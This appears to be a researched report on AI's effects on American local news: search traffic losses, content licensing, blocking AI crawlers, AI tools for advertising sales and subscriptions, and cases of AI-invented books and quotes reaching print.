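Suppose a resident searches Google for the date the town's swimming pool opens. On an ordinary results page, the resident may click on the local newspaper's story, which earns the newspaper a little advertising money and a chance to offer its newsletter. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews for all American users. These are short answers that a model writes from pages Google has found. They appear above the ordinary links, so anyone who wants the full story has to scroll further to find it. The resident no longer needs to visit the newspaper's site, even if the newspaper supplied the date. A resident who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT instead never opens a results page.

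An early study of the effect, the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that had one. About 18% of all searches produced a summary.

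This was not an experiment, and Google doesn't show summaries at random. They appeared much more often when people typed whole questions, and a question with a short answer might bring few clicks anyway. The summaries may therefore have caused less than the full difference. If they caused all of it, the share of clicks that ordinary results lose is

share of searches with a summary × (15 − 8)/15,

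or about 8% in Pew's data. Summaries have since become more common. Guaglione (2026), in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, reports that they appeared in 25.8% of Google searches on desktop computers in July 2025 and 39.4% in June 2026. The same formula puts the loss at 12% in 2025 and 18% in 2026. The real loss could be higher if people have come to rely on the summaries more, or have moved to chatbots.

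### What publishers' traffic figures show

Publishers report larger losses than that. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives figures from Chartbeat, whose software measures traffic on thousands of websites around the world. Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% at small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47% at medium-sized ones (10,000 to 100,000) and 22% at large ones. Larger publishers may be better protected because readers know their names and go to them directly. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of the page views that publishers got from other sites and services.

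Chartbeat also found that publishers' total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal after an election year. More readers came directly or through email and apps, which partly made up for the lost search visits.

The biggest American news sites have lost much more. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that combined visits to the top 50 fell by 37% between July 2024 and July 2026. Visits from search fell only slightly more, by 42%. If search supplied 32% of visits in 2024, visits from everywhere else must have fallen by about 35%. AI search can't easily explain the fall in those other visits, although some people may now ask a chatbot for the news instead of opening a news site. July 2024 was also an exceptional month, with an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential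 race. Compared with July 2023, visits were down by a little over a fifth.

### The local picture

Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism found that traffic to local newspapers' websites fell 50%, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Writing for a Japanese trade site, 久遠 (2026) reports in *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* that the drop took place over four years. That is an average fall of about 16% a year.

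Medill's 2025 report had already found that traffic to 100 of the largest newspapers fell by more than 45% in four years, according to a summary from Claremont McKenna College. AI Overviews were available to all Americans for only slightly more than the last of those years. Most of the loss therefore had other causes, unless nearly all of it came at the end.

The 2026 report also counts 238 news deserts, 26 more than a year before and the largest rise in at least five years. One of the researchers explains in the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) that these are counties with no professional news source based there. AI search is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) describes small newspapers with thin margins whose print advertising was shrinking while the price of newsprint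 rose by nearly 18% in a year. Others closed or merged because their owners retired and could not find a buyer. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed. Lost web traffic may have hurt newspapers further by slowing the growth of their digital income, but the price of paper is a bigger threat to a weekly that earns most of its money in print.

Culpepper (2026), in *Traffic is declining for local newspapers*, reports that the most-visited local newspaper sites had less traffic in July, August and September 2026 than a year earlier. Nieman Lab can now make this comparison because it has a full year of monthly data from Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites. Visits to PennLive, the site of the Harrisburg Patriot-News, fell 34%, from about 12.5 million in August 2025 to 8.2 million in August 2026, even though its traffic had risen 78% since July.

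Some outlets gained readers, for reasons that had little to do with AI:

| Outlet | Gain over the previous month | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bozeman Daily Chronicle, Montana | 49% (August) | A new website with faster pages and fewer categories |
| Cape Coral Breeze, Florida | 139% (August) | A vote on the best local businesses |
| The Cornell Daily Sun, New York | Almost 500% (September) | The paper broke the story of a major lawsuit |
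| The Orange County Register, California | 54% (May) | Live coverage of a chemical tank that might explode |

The last figure comes from beSpacific's *Readers turned to these local newspapers for real-time safety updates* (2026), a notice of an earlier Nieman Lab round-up. These gains cover one month, so they can't be compared with PennLive's fall over a year, and a site with little traffic can double it easily. September is also the first full month of Cornell's academic year. Abu-Fadel (2026) adds in *Local newspaper traffic keeps falling, but some outlets posted sharp gains* that it isn't yet clear whether the gains will last. But an AI summary can't replace a vote in a local contest, and it can't report a lawsuit before a journalist has found it. The Breeze also sent voters through its home page so that they would see its news, and its publisher says this had some success.

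### How much of the loss is due to AI search?

Grant (2026) points out in *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* that no published figures isolate visits from search to American local news. Grant's poll of newspaper executives gives a rough limit. Two thirds of them said Google search supplied a third or less of their traffic, so a newspaper in that group would lose at most a third of its visits if it lost all its Google search traffic. At such a newspaper, a fall near the top of the 25% to 50% range that Fran Wills gives for local media would need other causes too.

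Even so, about two thirds of the executives expect visits from search to fall by at least 25% over the next year, and none expects them to rise.

Google can also cut traffic by changing how it ranks stories, even without AI answers. Its Discover feed suggests articles on people's phones, and an update in February 2026 cut Syracuse.com's placements there by 36%. The losses were concentrated in Florida and California, while its New York audience held steady. An earlier update, in December, cut Discover clicks for one operator of four news sites from over 100,000 a day to zero, according to PPC Land's *Media leaders expect 43% more traffic losses as AI reshapes journalism*. Losing readers in Florida probably hurts a local newspaper less than losing readers in its own county, since local advertisers have little use for distant readers.

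Some evidence suggests that local reporting is less exposed to AI search than other material. Grant cites an analysis of 1,200 publishers by the advertising company Index Exchange, which found that requests to fill ad slots fell by 7% in 2025 on news and politics pages and by 40% to 50% on health and careers pages. The company says this is because Google shows far fewer AI Overviews for news. A local site that also publishes recipes, health advice or guides to national events may lose visitors to those pages first.

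AdExchanger notes that social media companies had already reduced traffic by keeping users on their own platforms. A publisher can also reduce its own page views by tightening its paywall or giving up casual visitors to focus on loyal ones. Cuts to reporting give people fewer reasons to visit. Keierleber reports that McClatchy executives told staff that unique visitors had fallen by 39% in a year and paid digital subscribers by 17%. AI search may explain some of the decline, but McClatchy has also cut costs aggressively since a hedge fund bought it in 2020.

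A publisher can partly separate these causes with Google's free Search Console, which records how often Google showed links to the site and how often people clicked them. If links appear as often as before but clicks fall, AI answers are a likely reason. If links also appear less often, the site may have dropped in the rankings, or people may be searching less for its subjects. The site's own traffic records will show losses from social media separately.

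### What the lost visits cost

A hypothetical local outlet gets 1,000,000 page views a month, 30% of them from search, and earns $15 in advertising per thousand views. If it loses a third of its search visits, it loses 100,000 page views and $1,500 a month, a tenth of its $15,000 in advertising income. In the table, only the size of the loss changes.

| Search visits lost | Page views lost per month | Advertising lost per month |
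|---|---|---|
| One third | 100,000 | $1,500 |
| 47%, Chartbeat's figure for medium-sized publishers | 141,000 | $2,115 |
| All | 300,000 | $4,500 |

The calculation assumes a search visitor is worth as much to advertisers as any other reader. It also leaves out subscriptions those visitors might have bought later.

These numbers partly support Wills's warning to Abu-Fadel that "efficiency savings cannot fund a newsroom" that loses much of its search traffic. The meeting service in the earlier example saved about 63 hours a month, worth $1,890 at $30 an hour. That would be enough to cover the loss of a third of search visits, but not the loss of 47%. It may cover neither, because saved hours bring in no cash unless the publisher pays for fewer hours or uses the saved ones to earn money. The publisher can also save those hours only once, while its search traffic may fall again next year.

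### What a licence sells and how publishers get paid

Under a content licence, an AI company pays to use a publisher's work. The company may want the archive to train a model, which can then run without access to the text. Or it may want current articles for retrieval, in which the system looks up a story when somebody asks a question and uses it to write or check the answer. A licence can also cover showing passages or headlines to users. For local media, retrieval is probably the more lasting business, because AI systems need new articles to answer questions about events after their training, such as a council decision made last night.

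Payment usually takes one of three forms, and each has a different drawback for a small outlet:

- **A flat fee** is predictable, but the publisher has to agree to it before knowing how much the AI company will use its work. The illustrative outlet would need $18,000 a year to replace its lost $1,500 a month.
- **Payment per use** rises with demand. Perplexity, an AI search company, says it will pay outlets according to how often people open their content in its Comet browser, how often it appears in search answers there and how often Comet's AI agent uses it, Columbia Journalism Review reports. At an invented rate of half a cent per use, the outlet would need 300,000 uses a month, as many as all the page views it used to get from search.
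- **A share of revenue** depends on the AI company's success. ProRata, which runs an AI answer service, pays publishers 50% of the revenue from it, according to the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association. If one in every 10,000 uses came from the outlet's stories, ProRata would have to earn $30 million a month for the outlet to receive $1,500.

Newer licensing deals are designed to distinguish between kinds of use. Yahoo has become the first licensee of a collective scheme that takes into account how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). An article that a system consults only to check a fact may earn less. That could hurt local newspapers, whose stories often contain one fact that a resident wants and nobody else has published.

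A single small outlet has little bargaining power, because an AI company can do without its stories and most users will never notice. The lawyers might cost more than the deal is worth. The outlet also doesn't know how often the AI company uses its stories, so it can't judge whether a price is fair. Even larger publishers are "negotiating blind" for this reason, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that USA Today Co. has sued OpenAI, but few county newspapers could afford to do the same.

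### Collective deals

In December 2025, the LMC announced a partnership with TollBit, a startup that helps publishers monitor AI companies' use of their work and charge for it. Members who install TollBit's software can see on a dashboard which AI scrapers are visiting their sites. *A challenging year but signs of progress for local news in 2026* (Dudley, 2026) reports that Wills called this only a beginning and that the LMC might eventually help negotiate payment for its members. The LMC's collective licensing effort aims to secure fair compensation and protect publishers' rights, but the LMC does not appear to have published prices or announced a deal with an AI company.

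By a rough calculation, such a deal would need to bring in about $10.8 million a year. If each of the LMC members' 200 million monthly visitors views three pages, about the rate at Local News Now, members get 600 million page views a month. With the same assumptions as in the example above, they would lose $900,000 a month. The yearly total is less than a fifth of the $60 million a year that the LMC says its existing partnerships and projects are worth, so it is not out of reach. Giving AI companies a reason to pay it would be harder. They would probably also want to pay by use, so most of the money would go to the largest outlets.

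Other collective arrangements are further along. The News/Media Alliance offers its members standard licences with two AI companies, ProRata and Bria, and says such offers are particularly valuable to smaller publishers that lack the resources to negotiate directly. According to Digiday, the Alliance works out the legal terms, and each publisher that opts in signs its own contract. This saves publishers legal fees but gives them less leverage than a joint refusal to sell would. The contracts are probably separate partly because American competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree on a price.

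Local publishers elsewhere are joining forces with much larger ones. The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian and other British media brands founded SPUR, a coalition that is developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework, according to the Reuters Institute. Granger (2026) reports in *AI doesn't adhere to borders* that SPUR added 40 members in October 2026, from The New York Times to the local site Blog Preston.

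Apple has approached publishers directly, offering partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, to supply its Siri AI assistant, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (2026). The financial terms are secret, so other local publishers can't use them as a benchmark. Comscore found that ChatGPT's share of the questions and requests people typed into chatbots fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026, while Gemini and Claude grew, so a publisher would now need several licences to be paid for most of the use of its work.

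### Should local media block AI crawlers?

AI companies collect articles with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their text. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but they can ignore the request. Services such as Cloudflare, which sits between a website and its visitors, can block crawlers from loading the page. TollBit can redirect them to a payment page.

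The main argument for blocking AI crawlers is that it gives publishers bargaining power, since an AI company has little reason to buy what it can take for free. A publishing executive told Digiday that the major AI companies took notice when Cloudflare made it possible to block AI crawlers by default. Trusted Media Brands, a magazine publisher, uses both TollBit and Cloudflare and says the barriers give it somewhat more leverage in licensing talks, although some bots still get through. Wills argues that no publisher can sustain the alternative of letting bots keep taking members' work without paying.

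Publishers that block chatbots also lose little traffic. Tobitt found that generative AI supplied 0.4% of visits to the top 50 American news sites in July 2026. At that rate, the illustrative outlet would get 4,000 page views a month from chatbots, worth $60.

Google has long used the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocks it to avoid the summaries also disappears from the search results. After losing a third of its search visits, worth $1,500 a month, the illustrative outlet would still get 200,000 page views from search, worth $3,000 a month. Blocking Google in protest would mean giving up that income too. Even so, some publishers were considering opting out of Google entirely, Nieman Lab reported in July 2026.

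Blocking has other possible drawbacks. A chatbot that can't read the local newspaper may answer from an out-of-date government page, or from a rival's rewrite of the newspaper's story. Residents would then get worse information, and the newspaper would lose the credit. If chatbots one day send news sites many more readers, the outlets that blocked them may also struggle to get noticed.

Most small outlets would probably do best to keep letting Google crawl their sites and block the crawlers of companies that neither pay nor send readers. A newspaper that does this alone will earn nothing from it, because no AI company needs one newspaper's articles. But if thousands of LMC outlets did it, chatbots would have trouble answering questions about many American towns, and AI companies would have a stronger reason to pay.

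## Can AI raise local media's revenue?

AI can help local media find advertisers and keep subscribers, but few publishers have shown how much money it brings in. The best evidence comes from The Boston Globe, where researchers used machine learning to choose which subscribers should get a discount. The Seattle Times has described its advertising project in detail but has not published a revenue total.

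### Where the money comes from

In the Local Media Consortium's annual survey, released in February 2026, nearly half of respondents said their digital revenue had risen in 2025.

| Change in 2025 | Up | Flat | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digital revenue | 47% | 24% | 19% |
| Digital advertising | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| Subscriptions and donations | 30% | 33% | 6% |

The rows add up to less than 100%, probably because some respondents didn't know or had no income of that kind. McCormick reports that 92% of respondents earned digital advertising revenue and 53% sold digital subscriptions. The LMC says subscription growth has levelled off, but five times as many respondents reported a rise in reader revenue as reported a fall. Respondents were much more likely to report a fall in advertising revenue than in reader revenue.

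The share of companies with rising digital revenue has changed little while AI assistants have spread. It was 49% in 2023, according to MediaPost's *Digital Ad Revenue Improves For Almost Half Of Local Media*, and 45% in 2024, according to Nieman Lab. Any effect of AI has been too small to show up in these figures. AI may still have helped, since different companies answer each year and their revenue might have been lower without it. MediaPost's *Whipping Up Advertising* also attributes little of the industry's latest shift towards advertising to AI.

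Publishers' forecasts are a poor guide to their future digital revenue. In the 2023 survey, almost 80% expected it to rise the following year, but only 45% later said it had. In the latest survey, 85% expected it to rise or hold steady in 2026.

The local advertising market is large enough that a small change in share would matter. BIA Advisory Services, a research firm, puts local advertising in the United States at $186.1 billion in 2026, or $176.4 billion without political advertising, according to Winslow (2026), in *BIA*. Local television stations account for $19.8 billion, including their digital advertising. BIA forecast in April that radio would receive about $12.5 billion, according to figures in Urban Insite's *BIA raises 2026 ad forecast*. Television and radio together make up about 17% of the market. Digital advertising of all kinds makes up 56%, according to MediaPost's *Local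 Ad Spend Forecast Revised To +8.1% This Year* (2026), and much of it goes to technology companies such as Google and Meta.

Most of this year's growth in the advertising market comes from the midterm elections. Without political advertising, the market grows only about 2%, so a publisher that wants to grow faster has to take business from competitors. BIA expects nearly $9 billion of non-political growth in 2027, and Editor and Publisher's *Where the ad dollars are going in 2027* asks how much of it local publishers will get.

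Forecasters disagree about how traditional media are doing. BIA expected broadcast radio revenue to rise 1.8% in 2026. Borrell Associates, the LMC's research partner, expects radio advertising to fall 4.5% and local digital advertising to grow 8.6% (Coats, 2026, *Borrell Upgrades Local Ad Forecast On Digital Strength*). The two firms may count different things, but a publisher needs a better baseline than either forecast to tell whether AI has raised its sales.

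### Selling advertising

AI can help a sales representative find a business that might advertise, propose a campaign, get the advertisement made and later show the client what the campaign achieved.

The Seattle Times started with the first. Its representatives spent hours researching possible clients, which left less time to talk to them. Chivers (2025), in *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*, describes the "prospecting agent" the newspaper built. A representative opens a customised version of ChatGPT and asks for businesses of a certain type in a certain area. The agent compiles a list, then checks the newspaper's customer database for any that a colleague is already working on. It scores each business against criteria the newspaper chose, and a score of about 40 or more means the representative should act at once. For a promising lead, it writes a research report with sources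 and suggests questions for the first meeting. It can also look up who makes the decisions at the business and what the business spends on advertising, and draft a personalised message, according to Newsroom Robots' *How The Seattle Times uses AI to drive revenue in local news*.

Research that took hours now takes minutes. In the first week, one representative found a business the newspaper would never have called and made an immediate sale. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) says the agent "has led directly to new sales", but does not give their number or value. OpenAI sells the software and helps fund the fellowship programme that supplied the project's engineer, so it has good reason to publicise a large figure if there is one. Representatives also made sales before they had the agent, and its effect cannot be measured without knowing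 how many.

The project had problems that other publishers should expect. Early versions got facts wrong, so the team added source citations and a step to confirm results. It also abandoned its first interface because representatives already did their research in ChatGPT and the team wanted the agent to fit that habit. The Lenfest Institute has published the code, which saves other newspapers some of the work. They would still have to choose their own criteria and connect their customer records, and some small newspapers have no proper system for keeping such records. Matt Paxton, who publishes The News-Gazette in Lexington, Virginia, wants AI to provide a simple system that would combine existing spreadsheets and suggest prospects.

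Paxton was one of 50 American newspaper executives in a poll that Grant (2026) describes in *Dear AI*. When asked what one thing they would have AI build for their business, more than a third chose something to increase sales. One executive in the northeast already had a tool that drafts proposals. It compares the client's answers about what the business needs with information about the industry, then picks suitable products and prices from the newspaper's rate card. This should be fairly safe to automate, since a manager can check the prices against the rate card. The other executives described tools they wished for. Their answers support the LMC's view that this kind of AI is still uncommon, but can't show that it makes money.

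A finished advertisement may persuade small advertisers more than a proposal does. Editor and Publisher's *The best ad sales pitch* describes Magic Spec, a tool from Broadstreet Ads that builds a sample advertisement from a prospect's own website. Diane Bedard took a sample to lunch with a tourism agency, which immediately asked the price and bought it. Models that generate text and images make samples cheap enough to produce for every prospect, even though many will say no. The sales representative still has to check them, because an invented discount or the wrong opening hours would embarrass both companies.

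The New York Times has its own software, BrandMatch, that uses language models to place advertisements beside suitable articles. It has supported more than 150 campaigns since 2024, according to EMARKETER's *New York Times ad tech lifts revenues as AI fuels contextual precision*. The company's advertising revenue rose 11.8% in the third quarter of 2025, and its digital advertising revenue rose more than 20%. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes, and a county newspaper has far fewer articles and readers to match with advertisers.

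AI can also write the monthly report to the client. Software gathers the views, clicks and phone calls from each campaign, and a model summarises them in plain language. A good report may help keep a client, and one who pays $600 a month for eight months instead of six brings in $1,200 more. But a model can exaggerate weak results, and the client will eventually check their own sales, so the report should include bookings or sales wherever the business can count them. One advertising buyer told Digiday in 2024 that she would pay to use a publisher's AI tool only if it produced much better results or gave her client access to better advertising space.

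### What more sales calls are worth

A hypothetical sales team contacts 200 businesses a month and signs 3% of them, or 6 new clients. With AI, it contacts 400. The extra prospects are less likely to sign, so the team signs 2% overall, or 8 clients. If each client pays $600 a month, the two additional clients bring in $1,200 a month before costs.

The gain depends on how far the closing rate falls.

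| Closing rate with 400 contacts | New clients | Change in monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | +$3,600 |
| 2% | 8 | +$1,200 |
| 1.5% | 6 | $0 |
| 1% | 4 | −$1,200 |

The additional 200 contacts also take time. At 15 minutes each, they take 50 hours, or $1,500 at $30 an hour, which is more than the two clients pay in their first month. If the clients stay for six months, they pay $7,200. That is a good return if the newspaper is selling space on its own website, which costs little to provide. If it places their advertisements on Google and keeps 20% of what they pay, it earns $1,440 and loses $60.

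The team could also keep the number of contacts at 200 and choose them better. If it closed 4% of them, it would gain the same 8 clients without the additional 50 hours. This is the main attraction of scoring leads, as The Seattle Times does. Chivers lists how to avoid a flood of poor leads among the project's open questions. Quality also matters in a small county because the team can run out of businesses to contact. If the county has 2,400, a team that contacts 400 a month will have called all of them in six months.

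A single newspaper would struggle to find out whether its leads had improved. It would need about 5,300 contacts with AI and 5,300 without to reliably detect a rise from 3% to 4%, by the formula used earlier for headline tests. At 400 contacts a month, the test would last more than two years. This may be one reason publishers tell stories about individual sales.

### Services to small businesses

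Many local media companies also sell marketing help. A restaurant may need a website, accurate listings on Google Maps, replies to its reviews and regular posts on social media, but its owner has little time for them. A newspaper that already sells the restaurant advertising can offer to do this work too. It then earns a fee from marketing that appears elsewhere, including on the platforms that took much of the newspaper's advertising.

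The Seattle Times' *Creative Timelines* covers websites, search engine optimisation, listings, reputation management, social media, paid search and direct mail. A new website takes four weeks, and most of the other digital services take five business days. A chatbot can write a week of social media posts in a minute, so a business buying these services may question their value.

Businesses are already trying to do more of their marketing themselves. Borrell found that 60% of small and mid-sized businesses use AI for marketing tasks, according to Barrett Media's *60% of SMBs Using AI for Marketing Tasks, Borrell Associates Data Shows*. Like the LMC's 97%, this figure could include businesses that have used AI only once. AI is also spreading to work that used to need a production crew. Localogy, which covers local marketing technology, reports that the AI company Creatify and the cable company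 Comcast have partnered to let small businesses make and distribute video advertisements.

Local sales forces were shrinking before AI tools became widely available. The number of advertising sales agents and managers in the United States fell from 177,000 in 2010 to 119,000 in 2024, while the number of marketing managers rose to nearly 400,000. Newspapers, radio, television and cable lost nearly two thirds of their sales agents and managers between 2014 and 2024, and ChatGPT was available for only the last two of those years. A sales representative today is more likely to meet someone who knows marketing well and has AI to help.

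The LMC's survey suggests that the services business was weakening by 2025. The number of respondents who named agency services as a success fell 80% from the previous survey. The LMC attributes this to slower growth in the search and social media advertising that its members resell. It doesn't give the underlying shares for this figure or for its 383% figure for subscriptions.

In October 2026 the Local Media Consortium (LMC) and Borrell launched a benchmarking study of AI in small and mid-sized businesses, the second project of the LMC's AI Accelerator. The LMC wants to learn what local businesses need most and how local media could help them. It also plans to give businesses benchmarks, so that a plumber or a dentist could compare their use of AI with that of others. A sales representative could use those benchmarks to start a conversation with a business that has no interest in another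 advertising package. For publishers, the most useful finding would be which tasks businesses still want to pay somebody else to do. Many businesses may, like the LMC's own members, use a chatbot every day but have no AI tools that run by themselves. If so, local media could sell them the set-up and upkeep of such tools, though few LMC members have yet learned to do that for themselves.

Local advertisers are open to AI, but they want media companies to disclose when they use it and are wary of paying human rates for AI work, according to Borrell's data from August 2026 (Coats, 2026, in *Borrell*). The two concerns are connected, because a client who knows that AI did the work has a reason to ask for a lower price.

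A client discount can cancel what a newspaper saves by using AI. In an illustrative case, a $600 monthly service takes eight hours of staff time, at a cost of $240. AI cuts the time to three hours and the cost to $90, saving the newspaper $150. If the client negotiates a 25% discount, the client gets the whole saving. The newspaper would keep more of it by charging for something the client values, such as the number of bookings, instead of for hours of work. Hiding the use of AI would protect the price for a while, but the newspaper would risk losing the trust that leads local businesses to buy from it.

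Advertising AI as a feature probably won't justify a higher price either. In a survey by Localogy and the website software company Duda, 57% of small businesses had been offered software with AI, and 69% of those had used it. Only 31% said the AI influenced their decision to adopt or buy the software, according to Localogy's *New Research Data*.

Gordon Borrell, who runs the research firm, thinks growth will come from smaller businesses, video and demand for trusted advice, according to Editor and Publisher's *Borrell*. Advice seems the least exposed to competition from chatbots, since a representative who has worked with forty shops in a town knows things about its customers that no model was trained on. Advice is also hard to automate, so it may bring in revenue without much help from AI.

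AI search has created a new service, helping businesses appear when somebody asks a chatbot for, say, a good electrician. Editor and Publisher's *Are your advertisers missing from AI answers?* promotes Rambunctious Rhino, which supplies this service for publishers to sell under their own brands. Businesses do need this help, but the article is a vendor's pitch, and no publisher can control what a chatbot recommends. Before selling the service widely, a newspaper could ask several chatbots the same questions every week and compare the results for clients with those for similar businesses that hadn't bought it.

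### Paywalls and subscriber discounts

Most news sites with a paywall give every reader the same number of free articles. A propensity model, which estimates how likely a given reader is to subscribe, lets the site treat readers differently. The publisher starts with records of past readers, such as how often they visited in a month and whether they received a newsletter, and notes which of them subscribed in the next month. The model learns how much weight to give each fact. In a simple version, with invented weights, a reader's score is

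*z* = −7 + 0.2 × visits + 1.5 if the reader gets the newsletter,

and the probability of subscribing is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Somebody with 15 visits and the newsletter has a probability of about 7.6%. For somebody with one visit and no newsletter, it is about 0.1%.

The site then has to decide whether to show the paywall now. A reader who meets it may subscribe, but is more likely to leave, and the publisher loses the advertising income from the pages that reader would have viewed. The paywall is worth showing if

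increase in the chance of subscribing × value of a subscription > advertising income lost.

At $10 a month, a subscriber who stays for a year is worth $120. At $15 per thousand page views, a regular reader who would view 20 more pages without a paywall is worth 30 cents in advertising. If the paywall raises this reader's chance of subscribing by one percentage point, it brings in $1.20 on average, more than the lost advertising. A visitor who came from Google for one story might view two pages, worth 3 cents. If the paywall raises this visitor's chance of subscribing by only 0.01 percentage points, it brings in 1.2 cents on average, so the site does better to show the story and perhaps offer a free newsletter.

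A propensity model doesn't measure the first term in the rule, which is the change that the paywall makes. The reader with a 7.6% chance might have been about to subscribe anyway. To measure that change, the publisher has to show the paywall to a random half of similar readers and compare the two groups.

The LMC has long expected local outlets to adopt such models. In predictions it wrote for Nieman Lab, it said outlets would use them to decide whether each piece of content should earn money from subscriptions, advertising or donations, and that strict paywalls would become less common. Choosing by article makes sense, since Martin and colleagues found that the most popular stories are often not the ones that sell subscriptions. But regional publishers have released very few test results.

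Publishers can use the same method to reduce churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. The model estimates who is likely to leave, and the publisher offers those people a discount. But people who would have stayed at full price may also take it. In a hypothetical example, a model picks out 100 subscribers, of whom 25 are about to cancel, and the publisher offers each of the 100 $5 off per month for three months. The other 75 accept, which costs the publisher $1,125. If the offer persuades 5 of the 25 to stay for another year, they pay $525 in total, leaving the publisher $600 worse off than if it had done nothing. If a more accurate model picked out only 50 subscribers, including the same 25, the cost would fall to $375 and the publisher would gain $150.

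The Boston Globe has tested discounts of this kind on a large scale. *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes*, a paper by Yang, Eckles and colleagues first circulated in 2020, describes two experiments with the Globe's digital subscribers. The researchers wanted to maximise revenue over several years but couldn't wait that long to choose the discounts, so they predicted each subscriber's long-term revenue from early behaviour and used the predictions to decide who should get which offer. When the long-term results from the first experiment came in, a policy based on them did no better than one based on the predictions. The researchers estimate that their approach earned the Globe $4 million to $5 million more over three years than its previous practice.

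This is much stronger evidence than one sale in Seattle, because the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of subscribers and measured revenue. It also comes from an LMC member. But the Globe is one of the country's largest regional newspapers, and it had help from a team of academics. A newspaper with 1,000 digital subscribers and 4% monthly churn loses 40 a month, which gives a model little data to learn from. To reliably detect a fall in monthly churn from 4% to 3%, the newspaper would need about 5,300 subscribers in each group.

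Nonprofit outlets depend more on donors and grants, where AI mostly helps with writing. Lauren Gustus, chief executive of The Salt Lake Tribune, told Grant that the paper uses AI to draft applications for smaller grants and to check them against the funder's questions. The Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, an investigative newsroom in Puerto Rico, built chatbots that draft and translate messages to donors in English and Spanish, according to OpenAI. These uses are cheap and easy to check, and a small outlet can start right away. But they may bring in less money than expected, because funders have a fixed amount to give away and other applicants have the same tools.

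### How much revenue are local media missing?

The LMC is right that local media have done little with AI to raise revenue. According to Werdmuller, about 20% of the 160 newsroom projects in Djordje Padejski's catalogue, or roughly 32, concern the business side. More than half of those, including every fundraising project, came from newsrooms in the AI programmes of one funder, the American Journalism Project. All the other newsrooms in the catalogue produced fewer than 16 over about three years.

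One explanation is that publishers see the opportunity but can't afford to try it. The American Journalism Project's newsrooms did build business tools once they had money and technical help, and The Seattle Times had an engineer from a funded fellowship. The other explanation is that publishers have considered the likely returns and decided to spend their own money elsewhere. A grant changes that decision without making the tool more profitable. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the number of projects doesn't show how much each one matters.

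The likely return depends heavily on the company's size. For a company with tens of thousands of digital subscribers, the Globe's result makes well-targeted discounts a reasonable investment, and the LMC can fairly call them a missed opportunity if the company hasn't tried them. A small weekly has more to gain from a better list of prospects and faster proposals. It needs little more than an AI assistant and a clear rate card for these, so it can get much of the benefit without building AI into its business. In marketing services, AI may well reduce revenue, as clients do more for themselves and expect to pay less for the rest.

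A revenue gain at one company also may not raise the industry's total. If a newspaper and a radio station in the same town both use AI to find advertisers, they will often call the same furniture shop, which has one advertising budget, so the newspaper may gain a client that the radio station loses. For local media as a whole to earn more, the shop has to spend more on advertising in total or move money away from Google and Meta, and nobody has yet shown that AI makes it do either.

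## What can go wrong for readers and staff?

Local newspapers have published invented books, people and quotations that came from AI, usually because everyone involved assumed someone else had checked them. Readers are more comfortable with AI that helps journalists than with AI that replaces them. Most want to know when a newsroom has used AI, although labels tend to make them trust a story less. There is much less evidence that AI has led to job losses at local outlets, where recent layoffs mostly have older financial causes.

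### How invented material got into print

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a supplement of summer features that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited the invented titles to real novelists. For example, it named Isabel Allende as the author of *Tidewater Dreams*. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, compiled the list with AI and did not check it. King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, supplied the supplement, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it too.

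Checking failed at three points. Buscaglia did not look up the 15 titles in a library catalogue, which would have taken about a quarter of an hour. King Features had a policy against AI-written material but passed on the list without finding the fakes. The Sun-Times did not normally review such supplements because it assumed that the supplier had edited them. Poynter reported that the newspaper had also lost many experienced journalists to buyouts that year, including its editorial page editor. The buyouts probably mattered less than the assumption about the supplier, since nobody in the newsroom had the job of reading the supplement.

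Two months later, the Wisconsin State Journal in Madison made a similar mistake with its own reporting. A front-page story in its Sunday edition about plans to redevelop a site called the Brayton Lot contained AI-generated quotes and false details, according to City Cast Madison's *The Inside Story on the State Journal's AI Scandal* (2025). The newspaper took the story down the same day, reported it again and dismissed the reporter, Audrey Korte.

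The State Journal blamed unauthorised use of AI, but its owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed the program Korte used, Microsoft's Copilot, on her work computer. Shreiner reports in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* that Korte told Isthmus, the Madison outlet that broke the news, she had received no training and no written AI policy. That is one side of an employment dispute, and reporters should know that the sources they quote exist, whatever the policy. Whoever edited the front page also missed the problem, which a phone call to the quoted source would have exposed.

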